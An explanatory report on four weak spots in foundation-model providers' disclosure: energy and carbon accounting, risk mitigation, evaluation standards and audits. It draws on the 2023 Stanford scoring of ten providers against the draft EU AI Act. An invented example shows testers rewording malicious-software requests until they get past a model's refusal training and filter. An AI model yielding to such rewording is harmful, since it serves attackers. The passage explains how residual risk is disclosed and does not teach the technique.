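# Energy Use, Risk Mitigation, Evaluation Standards and Audits: Four Gaps in What Foundation Model Providers Disclose

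## What disclosure is for, and what would count as good disclosure

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data such as text and images from the web, that its makers and others adapt to many uses. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are examples. European Union law uses the term "general-purpose AI model" and defines it similarly. A provider is an organisation, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or DeepSeek, that builds a foundation model and releases it or offers it to others. Many people use a provider's model without dealing with the provider, because another firm has built it into a product or hosts it on a cloud service.

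Outsiders can rarely see how much electricity went into a model, what went wrong in testing or what the company did about it. They depend on disclosure, the information a provider gives to the public, to customers or only to a regulator. Much of it appears in a system card (many companies say "model card"), a document the provider publishes with a model to report its tests, its risks and the measures against them. In June 2023 researchers at Stanford University scored ten providers against a draft of the EU's AI Act. Besides copyright, the weak points were uneven reporting of energy use, little information on how providers reduce risks and whether this works, no shared standards for testing, and almost no auditing ecosystem.

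### Who uses the information

*Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), lists the people who lose out when providers don't disclose information: businesses that want to know whether they can safely build on a model, academics who use models in research, policymakers, and consumers who want to understand a model's limits or seek redress for harm. Electricity planners lose out too. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline*, companies withhold their energy figures while investment in data centres strains the grid and helps to push up prices.

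These readers want different information. *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) borrows a test from financial reporting, where information is "material" if its absence could sway the decisions of a report's main readers. A benchmark score may matter to a researcher or a customer but very little to an investor. Wallace works for Partnership on AI, which publishes recommendations on corporate disclosure, and Allison-Hope consults for it, so both have a stake in more formal reporting. The test can exclude much of the energy data that a report's other readers need. A company-wide electricity total for the year may satisfy an investor, but it doesn't help a customer compare two models, and it is not much use to a planner who has to know where and when the load will fall.

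### Disclosure, conduct and verification

A provider can be open about bad practices. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities began in 2023, scores providers on 100 indicators. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) describes each indicator as a "concrete, specific, and decidable" aspect of transparency. A company that reveals heavy energy use, or pay below a living wage, still earns the point. Stanford HAI presents this as deliberate, since the index is meant to bring out facts and leave regulators and lawmakers to decide what has to change. A high score is therefore evidence of openness and only indirectly of responsible conduct, and a careful company may score low because it publishes almost nothing.

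Disclosure is also different from openness. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) uses "transparency" to mean public access to information and "openness" to mean public access to at least the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. Anyone can download and run an open model, but the download doesn't show how much energy the training took or which risks the company considered.

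Verification is a further step, in which someone other than the provider checks whether the information is true. Social media companies have a longer history of disclosure than foundation model providers. Google published a transparency report on government requests in 2010, and by 2021 about 88 technology companies had published similar reports. *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) describes how the platforms chose what to include and rarely gave outsiders enough access to confirm it. New voluntary reporting fell steeply after 2021. Disclosure improved where a law specified what companies had to report. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, X had to report its number of content moderators by language. More than 2,000 worked in English as a primary language, and at most two each in Dutch, Polish, Hebrew and several others. This was useful disclosure,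 though the figures still came from X.

### The first templates

Two proposals from 2018 shaped most of what providers publish now. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) suggested that every released model come with a one- or two-page record. Its nine sections include basic details, intended use, test data, results, ethical considerations and caveats. They mainly recommended that developers break test results down by group, and by combinations such as age and sex, because an average can hide poor results for particular groups. In their sample card for a program that detects smiles, the program was wrong much more often when it labelled older men as smiling than when it gave other groups that label.

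*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed that datasets come with a document explaining why their creators made them, what they contain, how the data was collected and who maintains them. The idea came from electronics, where every component has a datasheet listing its operating characteristics and test results.

The templates leave much of the four gaps uncovered. The model card has a prompt for the mitigation strategies developers used but not for how well they worked, and it has no field for energy. The datasheet has a question on energy and carbon footprint, but only for data collection. Neither template provides a way to check the answers. Gebru and colleagues state that a datasheet is not meant as proof of what a dataset contains. Mitchell and colleagues concede that a card's accuracy depends on its author's honesty, doubt that cards could soon be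 standardised enough to prevent misleading ones, and point to third-party auditing as a separate tool.

AI developers borrowed the datasheet from electronics without the standards behind it. The International Electrotechnical Commission has close to 20,000 experts who help write standards for how manufacturers make and test components such as capacitors. The questions on a model card are open-ended, and companies answer the ones they like. Bommasani and colleagues found that Meta's card for its Llama 2 model kept most of the original headings but skipped several of the questions under them. The first cards also described small programs with one job, whereas a foundation model has no single intended use to test it against. Mitchell and colleagues hoped that people affected by a model would use its card to pursue remedies, but *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) relays a concern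 that cards serve practitioners and regulators better than those people.

### What a complete answer contains

Suppose that an invented company, Aldermoor, releases an invented model called Saltmarsh.

A complete answer on energy gives a quantity, a boundary and a method. "We trained Saltmarsh in highly efficient data centres on renewable power" gives none of them. A bare figure of 9.4 gigawatt-hours would be better, but it could cover the chips alone or the whole building, and the last training run alone or the months of experiments before it. A strong disclosure would state that the final run took 9.4 gigawatt-hours over 71 days, metered for a whole building used for nothing else in that time, including cooling and idle machines. It would add that earlier experiments took roughly 5 more, which Aldermoor estimated from logged processor hours, and that both figures exclude the manufacture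 of the chips and all use after release. A reader could then work out an average draw of about 5.5 megawatts for the final run, though a planner would still want the peak and the location.

Two cases show why a disclosure should state its boundary and method. Bommasani and colleagues recommend as an example the accounting for BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, which lists the phases it covers, adds up the separate kinds of consumption and gives the source of its figure for the carbon intensity of French electricity. Wan and colleagues reproduce figures that the Israeli provider AI21 Labs disclosed in 2024 for training, which were between 570,000 and 760,000 kilowatt-hours of energy and between 2 and 300 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. The top of the energy range is a third above the bottom, while the top of the carbon range is 150 times the bottom, so nearly all of that spread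 must come from converting energy to carbon. Without the method, readers can't tell which end of the carbon range is more accurate.

A risk mitigation is a measure meant to make a harm from the model less likely or less severe, such as training the model to refuse certain requests or filtering its output. A complete account gives the risk, the mitigation, the mitigation's measured effect, and the residual risk, which is the risk that remains with the mitigation in place. Four indicators in the 2025 index cover whether the provider lists its mitigations, maps them to its list of risks, measures their effect, and publishes the code and prompts that would let others repeat the measurement. None of the four directly covers residual risk. A separate indicator covers risk thresholds, the levels at which a provider would add safeguards or hold a model back. Providers usually state these thresholds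 in a safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities they test for and which safeguards each one triggers.

In the weak version, Aldermoor states only that "Saltmarsh has robust, multi-layered safeguards against misuse." In the strong version, it reports test results for a specific risk, such as criminals using the model to write malicious software. Without safeguards, Saltmarsh complied with 410 of 500 test requests. With refusal training and a filter, it complied with 15. After hired testers spent a week rewording the requests, 60 got through. The safeguards also blocked 2% of legitimate security work. A release that gave only the fall from 410 to 15 would be accurate but would understate the residual risk by a factor of four, because real attackers reword their requests too. Disclosure doesn't settle whether 60 in 500 is tolerable, which is a question of conduct,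 but the strong version also includes who at Aldermoor accepted that level and against what threshold.

An evaluation tests what a model can do, how it behaves or how well a mitigation works, and a good report of one lets other people run it again. An evaluation standard is an agreed rule for how to run and report such tests. Without one, two scores on the same exam may not be comparable. When Google launched Gemini, it compared the model's score on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, with that of OpenAI's GPT-4. But Gemini was prompted to reason step by step, while GPT-4 was given five worked examples and no such prompt. Scores can also depend on the software used to run the exam, and Bommasani and colleagues cite work in which different implementations of MMLU gave noticeably different scores and sometimes changed the ranking of models.

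Train-test overlap, where test questions or close copies of them are in the training data, can also inflate a score, because the model may recall an answer instead of working it out. Outsiders can seldom measure the overlap, since the provider holds the data. Suppose Aldermoor announces that its model, Saltmarsh, scored 91% on a science exam of 1,000 questions. The score alone is weak disclosure. In a strong disclosure, Aldermoor would also name the exact version of the model, publish its prompts and grading code, and say how many attempts the model had at each question. It would report that 400 of the questions were in the training data, and that Saltmarsh got 98% of those right and 86% of the rest. Both announcements would be true, but a customer with new problems to solve should plan on the 86%, which only the second announcement includes.

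### Public and confidential disclosure

Some of this should not be public. Questions that test whether a model will help with weapons could guide someone who wants to misuse it, and a company could train its next model on published questions. Providers give commercial reasons too. According to Wan and colleagues, Google argued that figures for computing power, combined with other details, could let rivals reverse-engineer its approach, and that disclosures about training data could help people poison that data. Google also cited the lack of an industry-standard method for environmental reporting. The commercial argument extends to energy totals, because anyone who knows which chips were used can roughly estimate computing power from the total.

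The security argument still deserves some suspicion. Eight of the thirteen companies in the 2025 index described how they protect their model weights from theft, including Anthropic and Google, which had cited security as a reason not to disclose on other indicators. Wan and colleagues add that companies also have a reason to stay silent about risks because admitting them can invite lawsuits.

Confidential disclosure to a regulator is the usual compromise. Bommasani and colleagues compared six government policies in early 2024. The US executive order of October 2023 had companies report only to the government, three others called for public disclosure alone, and the EU's AI Act divided its requirements among the public, other firms and the authorities. Only the AI Act had a requirement on energy use, but Wan and colleagues note that it requires little public disclosure. A regulator can use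 a confidential energy figure to enforce a rule, but customers, academics and grid planners are no better off unless the regulator shares some of the information.

### Who does the checking

First-party checking is the provider's own testing, and nearly everything in a system card starts there. Contracted checking is testing by outsiders whom the provider hires or invites, usually before release. They may see things the public cannot, but the provider can influence the timing, the scope and what gets published, and the contract terms are rarely public. Independent checkers set their own questions and publish what they like, but they generally have no more access than any customer.

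An audit is an independent check of a provider's claims or conduct against stated criteria, and it ends in a reported judgement. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want auditors to have secure access to non-public information and to judge a company against its own policies, the applicable rules and the industry's best practice. The full report would go to the board and in some cases to regulators, and a redacted version would be public. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess AI companies, and would gain from such a system. There is good precedent, though, for their argument that companies should not assess themselves, and for their concern about the auditors themselves. Public companies in the United States hire their own financial auditors, and after Enron and other accounting scandals Congress created a board in 2002 to set standards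 for those auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, along with disclosure of financial ties and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry. How much access auditors need is still being tested. The most extensive form is the embedded assessor, an outside evaluator with staff-like access inside an AI company.

Aldermoor's weak disclosure about audits is the familiar "We worked with leading external experts before launch." In the strong version, Aldermoor names the audit firm and states the fee, which it paid in advance. The firm had access to the test logs and to the model without its safeguards, and it interviewed eleven employees. It asked for the training data but did not get it. The firm checked six claims in the system card against Aldermoor's safety framework and found five supported. It could not confirm the sixth, the overlap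 figure for the science exam, without the training data. Aldermoor could correct factual errors and redact passages for security, and the published report marks each correction and redaction. The auditors date their findings and withdraw them if Aldermoor changes the filter.

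## Measuring the energy of training, 2019 to 2022

To train a model, a developer repeatedly runs data through it to set its weights. For a large model, this can occupy thousands of chips for weeks. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2023), in *Do Foundation Model Providers Comply with the Draft EU AI Act?*, described measuring the energy used in training as contentious. They cited two papers, from 2019 and 2021, whose estimates of the emissions from one experiment at Google differ by a factor of 88. Both papers used essentially the same formula, but their estimates differed because the researchers had different information about the experiment.

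### From chips to tonnes

A developer needs four numbers to calculate training energy: how many chips ran, how much power each drew on average, how many hours they ran, and the power usage effectiveness (PUE) of the data centre. PUE is the data centre's total energy divided by the energy that reaches its computers. At a PUE of 1.5, cooling and other overheads use half as much energy as the computers.

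Energy (kWh) = number of chips × average power per chip (kW) × hours × PUE

Emissions (kg CO2e) = energy (kWh) × carbon intensity of the electricity (kg CO2e per kWh)

CO2e (carbon dioxide equivalent) measures other greenhouse gases by the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect. Carbon intensity is the emissions from generating one kilowatt-hour of electricity.

In *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021) give the figures needed to calculate the energy used to train Transformer (Big), a small translation model. Training took 84 hours on eight Nvidia P100 chips, each drawing 296 watts on average, including its share of the memory, fans and other surrounding parts. In a data centre with the US average PUE of 1.59, the energy comes to 8 × 0.296 × 84 × 1.59, or about 316 kilowatt-hours. The average US grid emitted 0.429 kilograms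 of carbon dioxide equivalent per kilowatt-hour, so the training would emit 136 kilograms. In Google's Iowa data centre, with a PUE of 1.11, eight of Google's own chips could do the same training in about 19 hours, using 40 kilowatt-hours.

The chip count and the hours come from a developer's logs, but power is harder to determine. Many estimates use a chip's thermal design power, a rating close to the most power it should draw, because the manufacturer prints it on the data sheet. Google's TPU v3 is rated at 450 watts but averaged 283 in the training runs that Patterson and colleagues measured, so using the rating would overstate its energy use by 59%. The 300-watt rating of Nvidia's V100 is slightly too low, because the measured average of 325 watts includes the surrounding parts.

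Carbon intensity varies most. Lacoste, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying the Carbon Emissions of Machine Learning*, found a 40-fold range, from 20 grams per kilowatt-hour where the power is renewable to 820 where it all comes from fossil fuels. Published figures differ even for a single site. Lacoste and colleagues list 566 grams for Google's data centre in Council Bluffs, Iowa, while Patterson and colleagues give 478 for the same site in December 2020. Some of that difference may be real, because a grid's mix changes from year to year, but readers cannot separate the change in the grid from the change in method.

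### Clean power bought by contract

Location-based emissions are calculated from the energy mix of the grid where the computers run. Market-based accounting also credits a company for clean power it has bought by contract, often through certificates that each represent one megawatt-hour of renewable generation. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a standard for corporate carbon accounting, put few limits on where and when that power was generated. As Patterson and colleagues explain, a company could use power in Georgia in July and offset it with clean power bought in Montana in November.

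Patterson and colleagues report a location-based "gross" figure and a strict market-based "net" figure, which subtracts only clean power that Google bought on the same local grid for the same hour. In Iowa, where the wind blows strongly at night, this subtraction cut the carbon intensity from 478 grams per kilowatt-hour to 80. The 40-kilowatt-hour training run therefore emitted 19 kilograms gross and about 3 net. Google had also bought enough renewable energy since 2017 to match its annual consumption, and on that looser basis Patterson and colleagues put the remaining impact of training at Google at zero.

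Each of these answers is correct under its own rules. Researchers outside the large companies mostly ignored power contracts. *Towards the Systematic Reporting of the Energy and Carbon Footprints* (Henderson, Hu and colleagues, 2020) leaves them out because they may count clean energy that nobody has generated yet. The kilowatt-hours are the same under every rule, which is a good reason to publish them alongside any carbon figure.

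### The architecture search

An architecture search is a program that tries thousands of designs for a model and keeps the best. A team at Google used one to find an improved translation model, the Evolved Transformer, which they published in 2019. In *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019) at the University of Massachusetts estimated the search's energy use and carbon emissions. They trained an ordinary Transformer on their own hardware for up to a day and sampled the power it drew. They then scaled up these measurements using the training times in the published papers, a power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.58 and the average carbon intensity of US electricity.

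The paper estimated the search's emissions at 626,155 pounds of CO2e (284 tonnes), about five times what an average car emits in its lifetime, including fuel. Newspapers and websites then reported this as the emissions from training one model, but the paper's figure for training the Transformer without the search was 192 pounds. The paper's table probably added to the confusion, because it lists the search under the heading "Training one model (GPU)".

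Patterson and colleagues put the search at 3.2 tonnes. Most of them worked at Google, and they included everyone who had written the original paper. By their account, Strubell and colleagues' largest mistake was to assume that all 979 million training steps used the full-size Transformer. The Google team had screened its candidates on a smaller version, which cut the computation per step by a factor of 2.3, and in batches an eighth of the size, which cut it by another factor of 8. Correcting this mistake alone divides the estimate by 18.7, to 15.2 tonnes.

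The remaining factor of almost 5 came from the equipment. Google's chips used about 3.3 times less energy for the search than the P100s in the estimate would have, and the data centre had a PUE of 1.10. The local grid was about as carbon-intensive as the US average, so it made almost no difference. One error made the estimate too low, because Strubell and colleagues had put each P100 at 189 watts, while Patterson and colleagues measured 296 watts when training the same model.

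Strubell and colleagues could have made a much better estimate if they had known how much power a Google TPU drew. Their results include a second line for the search, which lists 32,623 hours on a single TPU chip, almost exactly the figure that Patterson and colleagues later gave. They left its energy and emissions blank because they could find no public information on the chip's power draw. With the 208 watts that Google later disclosed, and their own PUE and grid figures, that line would have shown emissions of about 4.6 tonnes. Their two estimates for the same search would have differed by a factor of about 60, which would have given them good reason to look for the mistake.

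The correction came from people defending their own project, and outsiders can't check the 208 watts. It is still convincing, because they set out every step and most of the gap comes from details in the 2019 Google paper that anyone can look up. They conceded that those details were scattered over several subsections and easy to miss, and thanked Strubell for her suggestions. They added that a single later model built on the search's result saved 48.5 tonnes of emissions in training, about 15 times what the search had emitted. A follow-up, *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022), said that outside estimates had been wrong by factors of 100 to 100,000 and urged researchers to publish emissions themselves.

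The less famous half of the 2019 paper has held up better because it used the researchers' own logs. Strubell and colleagues counted 4,789 training jobs over 172 days for one of their earlier language models, equivalent to about 60 chips running continuously. They estimated that training the model once emitted 39 pounds of carbon dioxide equivalent, while developing it emitted 78,468 pounds. Patterson and colleagues accepted that the final run understates the total, but doubted that anyone could verify a developer's claims about the experiments before it.

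### GPT-3

GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was trained on Microsoft's computers, so the Google researchers had no direct access to the hardware either. OpenAI had published the total computation, 3.14 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. It told Patterson and colleagues privately that each V100 chip had performed 24.6 trillion operations a second at 330 watts, and that the data centre had a PUE of 1.10.

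Dividing the total by the speed of one chip gives about 3.55 million chip-hours. An Nvidia press release suggested that OpenAI had used 10,000 chips, which would have taken 14.8 days. The chip count doesn't affect the energy estimate, since half as many chips would have taken twice as long. At 330 watts per chip, the training used 1,170 megawatt-hours, which the PUE of 1.10 raises to 1,287. At the US average of 0.429 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, the emissions are 552 tonnes, about as much as three round trips by a passenger jet between San Francisco and New York.

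The estimate depended heavily on the private figures. An outsider who assumed that a V100 ran at its peak speed of 125 trillion operations a second, five times what it achieved on GPT-3, would have estimated about 253 megawatt-hours. Henderson and colleagues had already shown that a count of operations is a poor guide to energy use. Across a range of image-recognition models, the number of operations explained only about 8% of the variation in energy use between designs, though it explained nearly all the variation within one family of models.

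The energy figure for GPT-3 is more certain than the carbon figure, because Patterson and colleagues had no carbon intensity for the data centre and used the national average. The same energy would have produced 310 tonnes near San Francisco or 948 tonnes in Iowa, at the carbon intensities Lacoste and colleagues list for two of Microsoft's US regions. The energy and carbon figures both cover only the final training run, not the experiments before it or any later use of the model.

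### BLOOM and the effect of the boundary

Unlike earlier researchers, Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat (2023) had access to the computer used to train the model they studied. Their paper, *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model*, was first released as a preprint in November 2022. BLOOM is about the size of GPT-3. BigScience, a project involving more than a thousand researchers, trained it on Jean Zay, a public supercomputer in France.

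Luccioni and colleagues first estimated BLOOM's emissions with the usual formula. The final training run took 1.08 million chip-hours, which at the rated 400 watts per chip comes to 433 megawatt-hours. At 57 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per kilowatt-hour of French electricity, that is 24.7 tonnes. The researchers then measured the power drawn by the part of the supercomputer that BLOOM had used. With the servers off, the network, storage and cooling drew 27 kilowatts. Idle servers added 64 kilowatts and training added another 109, so training accounted for only 54.5% of the total. They added 14.6 tonnes to their estimate for idle power.

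Power usage effectiveness (PUE) leaves out most of this. It counts all the power that reaches the computers as useful, including what keeps idle servers running. A PUE of 1.2 would have added only 5 tonnes to BLOOM's total.

Last, the researchers estimated emissions from manufacturing the hardware. They used 2,500 kilograms of CO2e for each server, from the maker's data sheet for a similar model, and 150 for each graphics chip. They spread these over six years of use at 85% occupancy and assigned BLOOM a share based on the hours it used, which came to 11.2 tonnes. Nvidia did not publish a footprint for its chips, so the 150 kilograms was a third party's estimate of the minimum. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026), a later study of a smaller model on the same supercomputer, used 164 kilograms, based on Nvidia's footprint for a newer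 chip, although that footprint covers only part of the manufacturing.

BLOOM's total therefore depends on where the count stops:

| What the total includes | Tonnes of CO2e |
|---|---|
| Final run, chips only | 24.7 |
| Final run, chips with a PUE of 1.2 | 30 |
| Final run, chips and idle power | 39.3 |
| Final run, chips, idle power and manufacture | 50.5 |
| All of the project's runs, chips only | 66.3 |
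| All of the project's runs, with idle power and manufacture | 123.8 |

The last figure is probably too low. The study gives 66.3 tonnes for the chips and 35.9 for manufacture across the whole project, and idle power in the same proportion as before would add about 39, for a total near 141. The figure for the final run's electricity may be too high. The measured 200 kilowatts over the 118 days of training comes to about 568 megawatt-hours and 32 tonnes, not 39. A chip's rated power already includes its idle draw, so adding idle power probably counts some of it twice. Luccioni and colleagues said they wanted the relative size of each part, not an exact number, and the study works well for that purpose.

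Hardware manufacture makes up 22% of the 50.5 tonnes, a share that depends as much on France's low-carbon electricity as on the hardware itself. Generating the same electricity on the average US grid of the time would have emitted nearly 300 tonnes, and manufacture would have been less than 4% of the total.

Comparing models is harder still because, as Luccioni and colleagues warn, accounting methods are not standardised. Their own comparison lists 1,287 megawatt-hours for GPT-3 and 433 for BLOOM, but only the GPT-3 figure includes the data centre's overhead. Excluding overhead, the GPT-3 figure is 1,170. A 2026 review, *The environmental impact of ICT in the era of data*, reprints the comparison with the same mismatch.

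The choice of grid can even reverse the ranking of two models. BLOOM used a third more energy than OPT, a Meta model of similar size, but emitted 25 tonnes to OPT's 70, entirely because it ran on French electricity. To account for such differences, *LLaMA* (2023) applied the US average carbon intensity to all the models it compared, including Meta's own. This is fairer to engineers who made their models efficient, but the resulting figures are not the models' actual emissions.

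### The tools and why few researchers used them

Several groups wrote software to automate these calculations. *Energy Usage Reports* (Lottick, Susai and colleagues, 2019) introduced a Python package that generated a report and compared the emissions with miles driven by car. In the same year, Lacoste and colleagues published a web calculator that estimates carbon emissions from the type of chip, the training time and the location of the server. It can be used after training and without access to the machine, but it does not account for how heavily the chips were used. When Patterson and colleagues tested it on models they had measured, its estimates ranged from about half to 1.6 times the measured emissions.

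Henderson and colleagues built a tool, experiment-impact-tracker, that measures energy use during training and takes three lines of code to add. A background process repeatedly reads the power figures that Intel and Nvidia chips report, and if several jobs share a machine, it attributes to each job its share of the energy. The tool then multiplies the total by a PUE, 1.58 unless the user changes it, and identifies the local grid from the machine's IP address. In California it fetches the grid's carbon intensity every five minutes. An experiment there emitted about a third less by day than by night because of solar power.

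CodeCarbon followed in 2021, from a team that included people behind the web calculator and the Energy Usage Reports. It adds up the power used by the processors, graphics chips and memory over time and multiplies the result by a carbon factor for the location. InExtenso (2024), a French research project, explains in a tutorial that such tools read the power directly where the hardware allows it. Otherwise they estimate it from the rated power and an assumed level of use, so one user of a tool may publish a measurement and another an estimate.

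Henderson and colleagues suspected that researchers didn't report energy use partly because doing so was complicated. In a sample of 100 papers from NeurIPS 2019, a leading machine learning conference, they found that one measured energy and none gave carbon emissions, though 45 gave a running time and 46 named the hardware. Tools for measuring energy removed much of the complication, but reporting still did not become routine. Luccioni and colleagues wrote in 2023 that papers seldom used the tools. *Exploring the Carbon Footprint of Hugging Face's ML Models* (Castaño, 2023) found that the proportion of models with reported emissions had stalled on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

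Part of the problem was technical. Luccioni and colleagues cite a survey which found that the tools gave widely different estimates, and a researcher who gets two different estimates may well publish neither. The tools also could not take readings from some hardware. Henderson had this problem with a later project, *Pile of Law* (2022), which used an unusual type of chip. The team could not get readings from it, was unsure of its rated power, and assumed that it resembled better-known chips. The paper also converts 201.6 kilowatt-hours into 480.6 kilograms of CO2e, which implies a carbon intensity higher than any grid could have. At the carbon intensity the team used for its main experiments, the result is 48 kilograms. A misplaced decimal point is an ordinary mistake, but this one was published even though Henderson had built a tool for making such estimates.

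The larger problem was that nobody had to report energy use. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a Stanford report, suggested that conferences award green badges and make energy figures a condition of submission. Either measure would have affected academics first, while the companies doing the largest training runs could release a model without submitting a paper.

Those companies hardly needed the tools. Patterson and colleagues called the energy calculation straightforward for anyone who had run the training, and said Google's employees could look up the monthly carbon intensity of its data centres internally. The obstacle for a provider of that size was willingness to publish. Some developers of open models did publish energy figures, based on better measurements than BLOOM's. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes how one team read the power of a single server every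 25 milliseconds throughout training and multiplied the average by the number of servers, for a total of about 391 megawatt-hours.

Outsiders were still estimating the figures for most other models years later. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) fills in missing data with assumptions and tests the results against published figures. Its method gave 220 tonnes for BLOOM, compared with published totals of 50 to 80, because it assumed the wrong location and electricity mix. For OpenAI's GPT-4 it gave 15,000 tonnes, close to an earlier estimate of 12,000 to 15,000. The BLOOM error was discovered because the BLOOM team had published its data. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 left out the hardware and the amount of computation, so the two GPT-4 estimates may agree only because they share the same assumptions.

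## The June 2023 scoring that named the gaps

On 14 June 2023 the European Parliament adopted its version of the AI Act by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. It was the first formal EU position to include duties for foundation models. A day later Bommasani and colleagues published their scores for ten providers. The Parliament's text was still a negotiating position, so no company had to comply with it yet.

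### How the scoring worked

The researchers found 22 requirements in the draft that applied to foundation model providers. They scored each provider on the 12 that they could judge from public information, using one flagship model per provider. Each requirement was worth 0 to 4 points, for a maximum of 48.

The two lead authors scored every provider separately, and a panel of all four authors then settled the final scores. The lead authors' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.74, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If both had used the five grades equally often, that score would mean they disagreed on about 25 of the 120 scores. This is good agreement for judgements of this kind, but it shows only that the two applied the scale similarly, and the scale itself may not have reflected the law well.

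Some of the ten omitted requirements were trivial, such as stating the provider's name. Others made little sense before the law was in place. One of these, the part of the draft closest to an audit, would have required models to reach appropriate levels of performance, safety and cybersecurity, assessed by methods such as evaluation with independent experts. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledged that they had omitted some of the most substantive requirements, so their scores understated how hard full compliance would be.

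### The scores

The table shows the totals and the four rows that cover energy, risk mitigation and evaluation. The figures come from the study's own score table. Two papers on other subjects, *Counter Turing Test CT^2* (2023) and *The Troubling Emergence of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023), reprint that table.

| Provider and model | Energy | Risks and mitigations | Evaluations | Testing | Total (of 48) |
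|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigScience, BLOOM | 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 36 |
| EleutherAI, GPT-NeoX | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 29 |
| Google, PaLM 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 27 |
| OpenAI, GPT-4 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 25 |
| Cohere, Command | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 23 |
| Stability AI, Stable Diffusion v2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 22 |
| Meta, LLaMA | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 21 |
| AI21 Labs, Jurassic-2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Anthropic, Claude | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
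| Aleph Alpha, Luminous | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 5 |

The ten providers averaged about 20 points in total, or 42% of the maximum. Copyright was the weakest area, with 7 of a possible 40 points across all ten.

**Energy.** The project's *Rubric for Grading Foundation Model Providers' Compliance* gives one point each for disclosing the energy used, the emissions, how the provider measured them, and any steps to reduce them. Bommasani and colleagues called reporting "uneven". Four providers scored 3 or 4 points and the other six scored 0 or 1. Google scored 0 for PaLM 2, although its own researchers had urged the field to publish emissions a year earlier.

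Under the rubric, providers get points for reporting a figure, regardless of its quality. BLOOM scored 4 points for reporting that covered idle power and hardware manufacturing. LLaMA also scored 4, although Meta calculated its emissions from the US grid average rather than the grid it used.

**Risk mitigation.** Providers could earn one point each for listing risks, listing mitigations, describing how far the mitigations reduce the risks, and justifying any risk left unmitigated. Nine of the ten providers scored at least one point. None earned the point for justifying unmitigated risks, so OpenAI and Google, which scored 3 each, must have earned the other three. Klyman told Axios, in *Today's AI models flunk EU's draft rules, study finds* (2023), that the most concerning finding was how often providers did not disclose the effect of their mitigations, because "we cannot tell just how risky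 some foundation models are".

The requirement behind the missing fourth point came from the draft, which called for a description of non-mitigated risks "with an explanation on the reason why they cannot be mitigated". To comply, a provider would have had to admit in writing to a harm it had not prevented, which carries legal risk. The words "cannot be mitigated" were also awkward, because providers can often reduce a remaining risk further, but only by blocking more legitimate use. In those cases, the honest explanation is that they chose not to.

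Two rows of the rubric cover evaluation. The first scores providers on whether they measured accuracy on several benchmarks, unintentional harms such as bias, intentional harms such as malicious use, and other properties such as robustness (whether performance holds up when inputs change) and calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right). Only OpenAI earned all four points. The second row, on testing, gives up to two points for the provider's own tests, one for evaluation by outsiders and one for external red-teaming, in which outsiders try to make the model misbehave. Half the providers scored 0 on this row. The rubric's example of outside evaluation is HELM, a set of tests run by the same Stanford centre, so the researchers were partly rewarding participation in their own project.

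The claim that there was no auditing ecosystem was probably right, but it is less well supported because the scoring did not measure auditing. A provider could have earned all eight points for evaluations and testing without any audit of its claims. In the paragraph on this gap, Bommasani and colleagues discussed missing tests and unfinished standards, and suggested that AI testbeds at NIST, the US standards agency, could lead to better ones.

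### Open and closed releases

Bommasani and colleagues found that open and closed models scored well on different requirements. EleutherAI, which released its model openly, scored 19 of 20 on data and computing resources. Google, which offered PaLM 2 only as a service, scored 11 of 12 on deployment. The deployment requirements cover labelling machine-generated content, naming the EU countries where the model is available and documenting the model for customers.

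The researchers reasoned that organisations that release models openly tend to value transparency, while companies with closed models treat their resources as a competitive advantage or, for copyrighted data, a liability. Closed models are also easier to monitor because every user goes through the provider.

The four open models in the table (BLOOM, GPT-NeoX, LLaMA and Stable Diffusion) earned 15 of 16 possible points on energy, while the six closed models earned 1 of 24. The open models earned 27% of the points on risks, evaluations and testing combined, and the closed models earned 39%, or 30% without GPT-4. Open release was therefore closely tied to whether a provider reported energy use, but only weakly to whether it reported on risks and tests.

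Anthropic, a company founded to work on AI safety, scored 1 out of 12 on those rows because it had published little about Claude.

### Could one provider do both?

No provider came close to the maximum of 48, so Bommasani and colleagues asked whether full compliance was realistic. They took the better of OpenAI's and BigScience's scores on each requirement and got a total of 42, or 87.5%. Given this result, and because documenting a model costs little compared with building one, they concluded that enforcing the 12 requirements would bring real change while "remaining within reach for providers".

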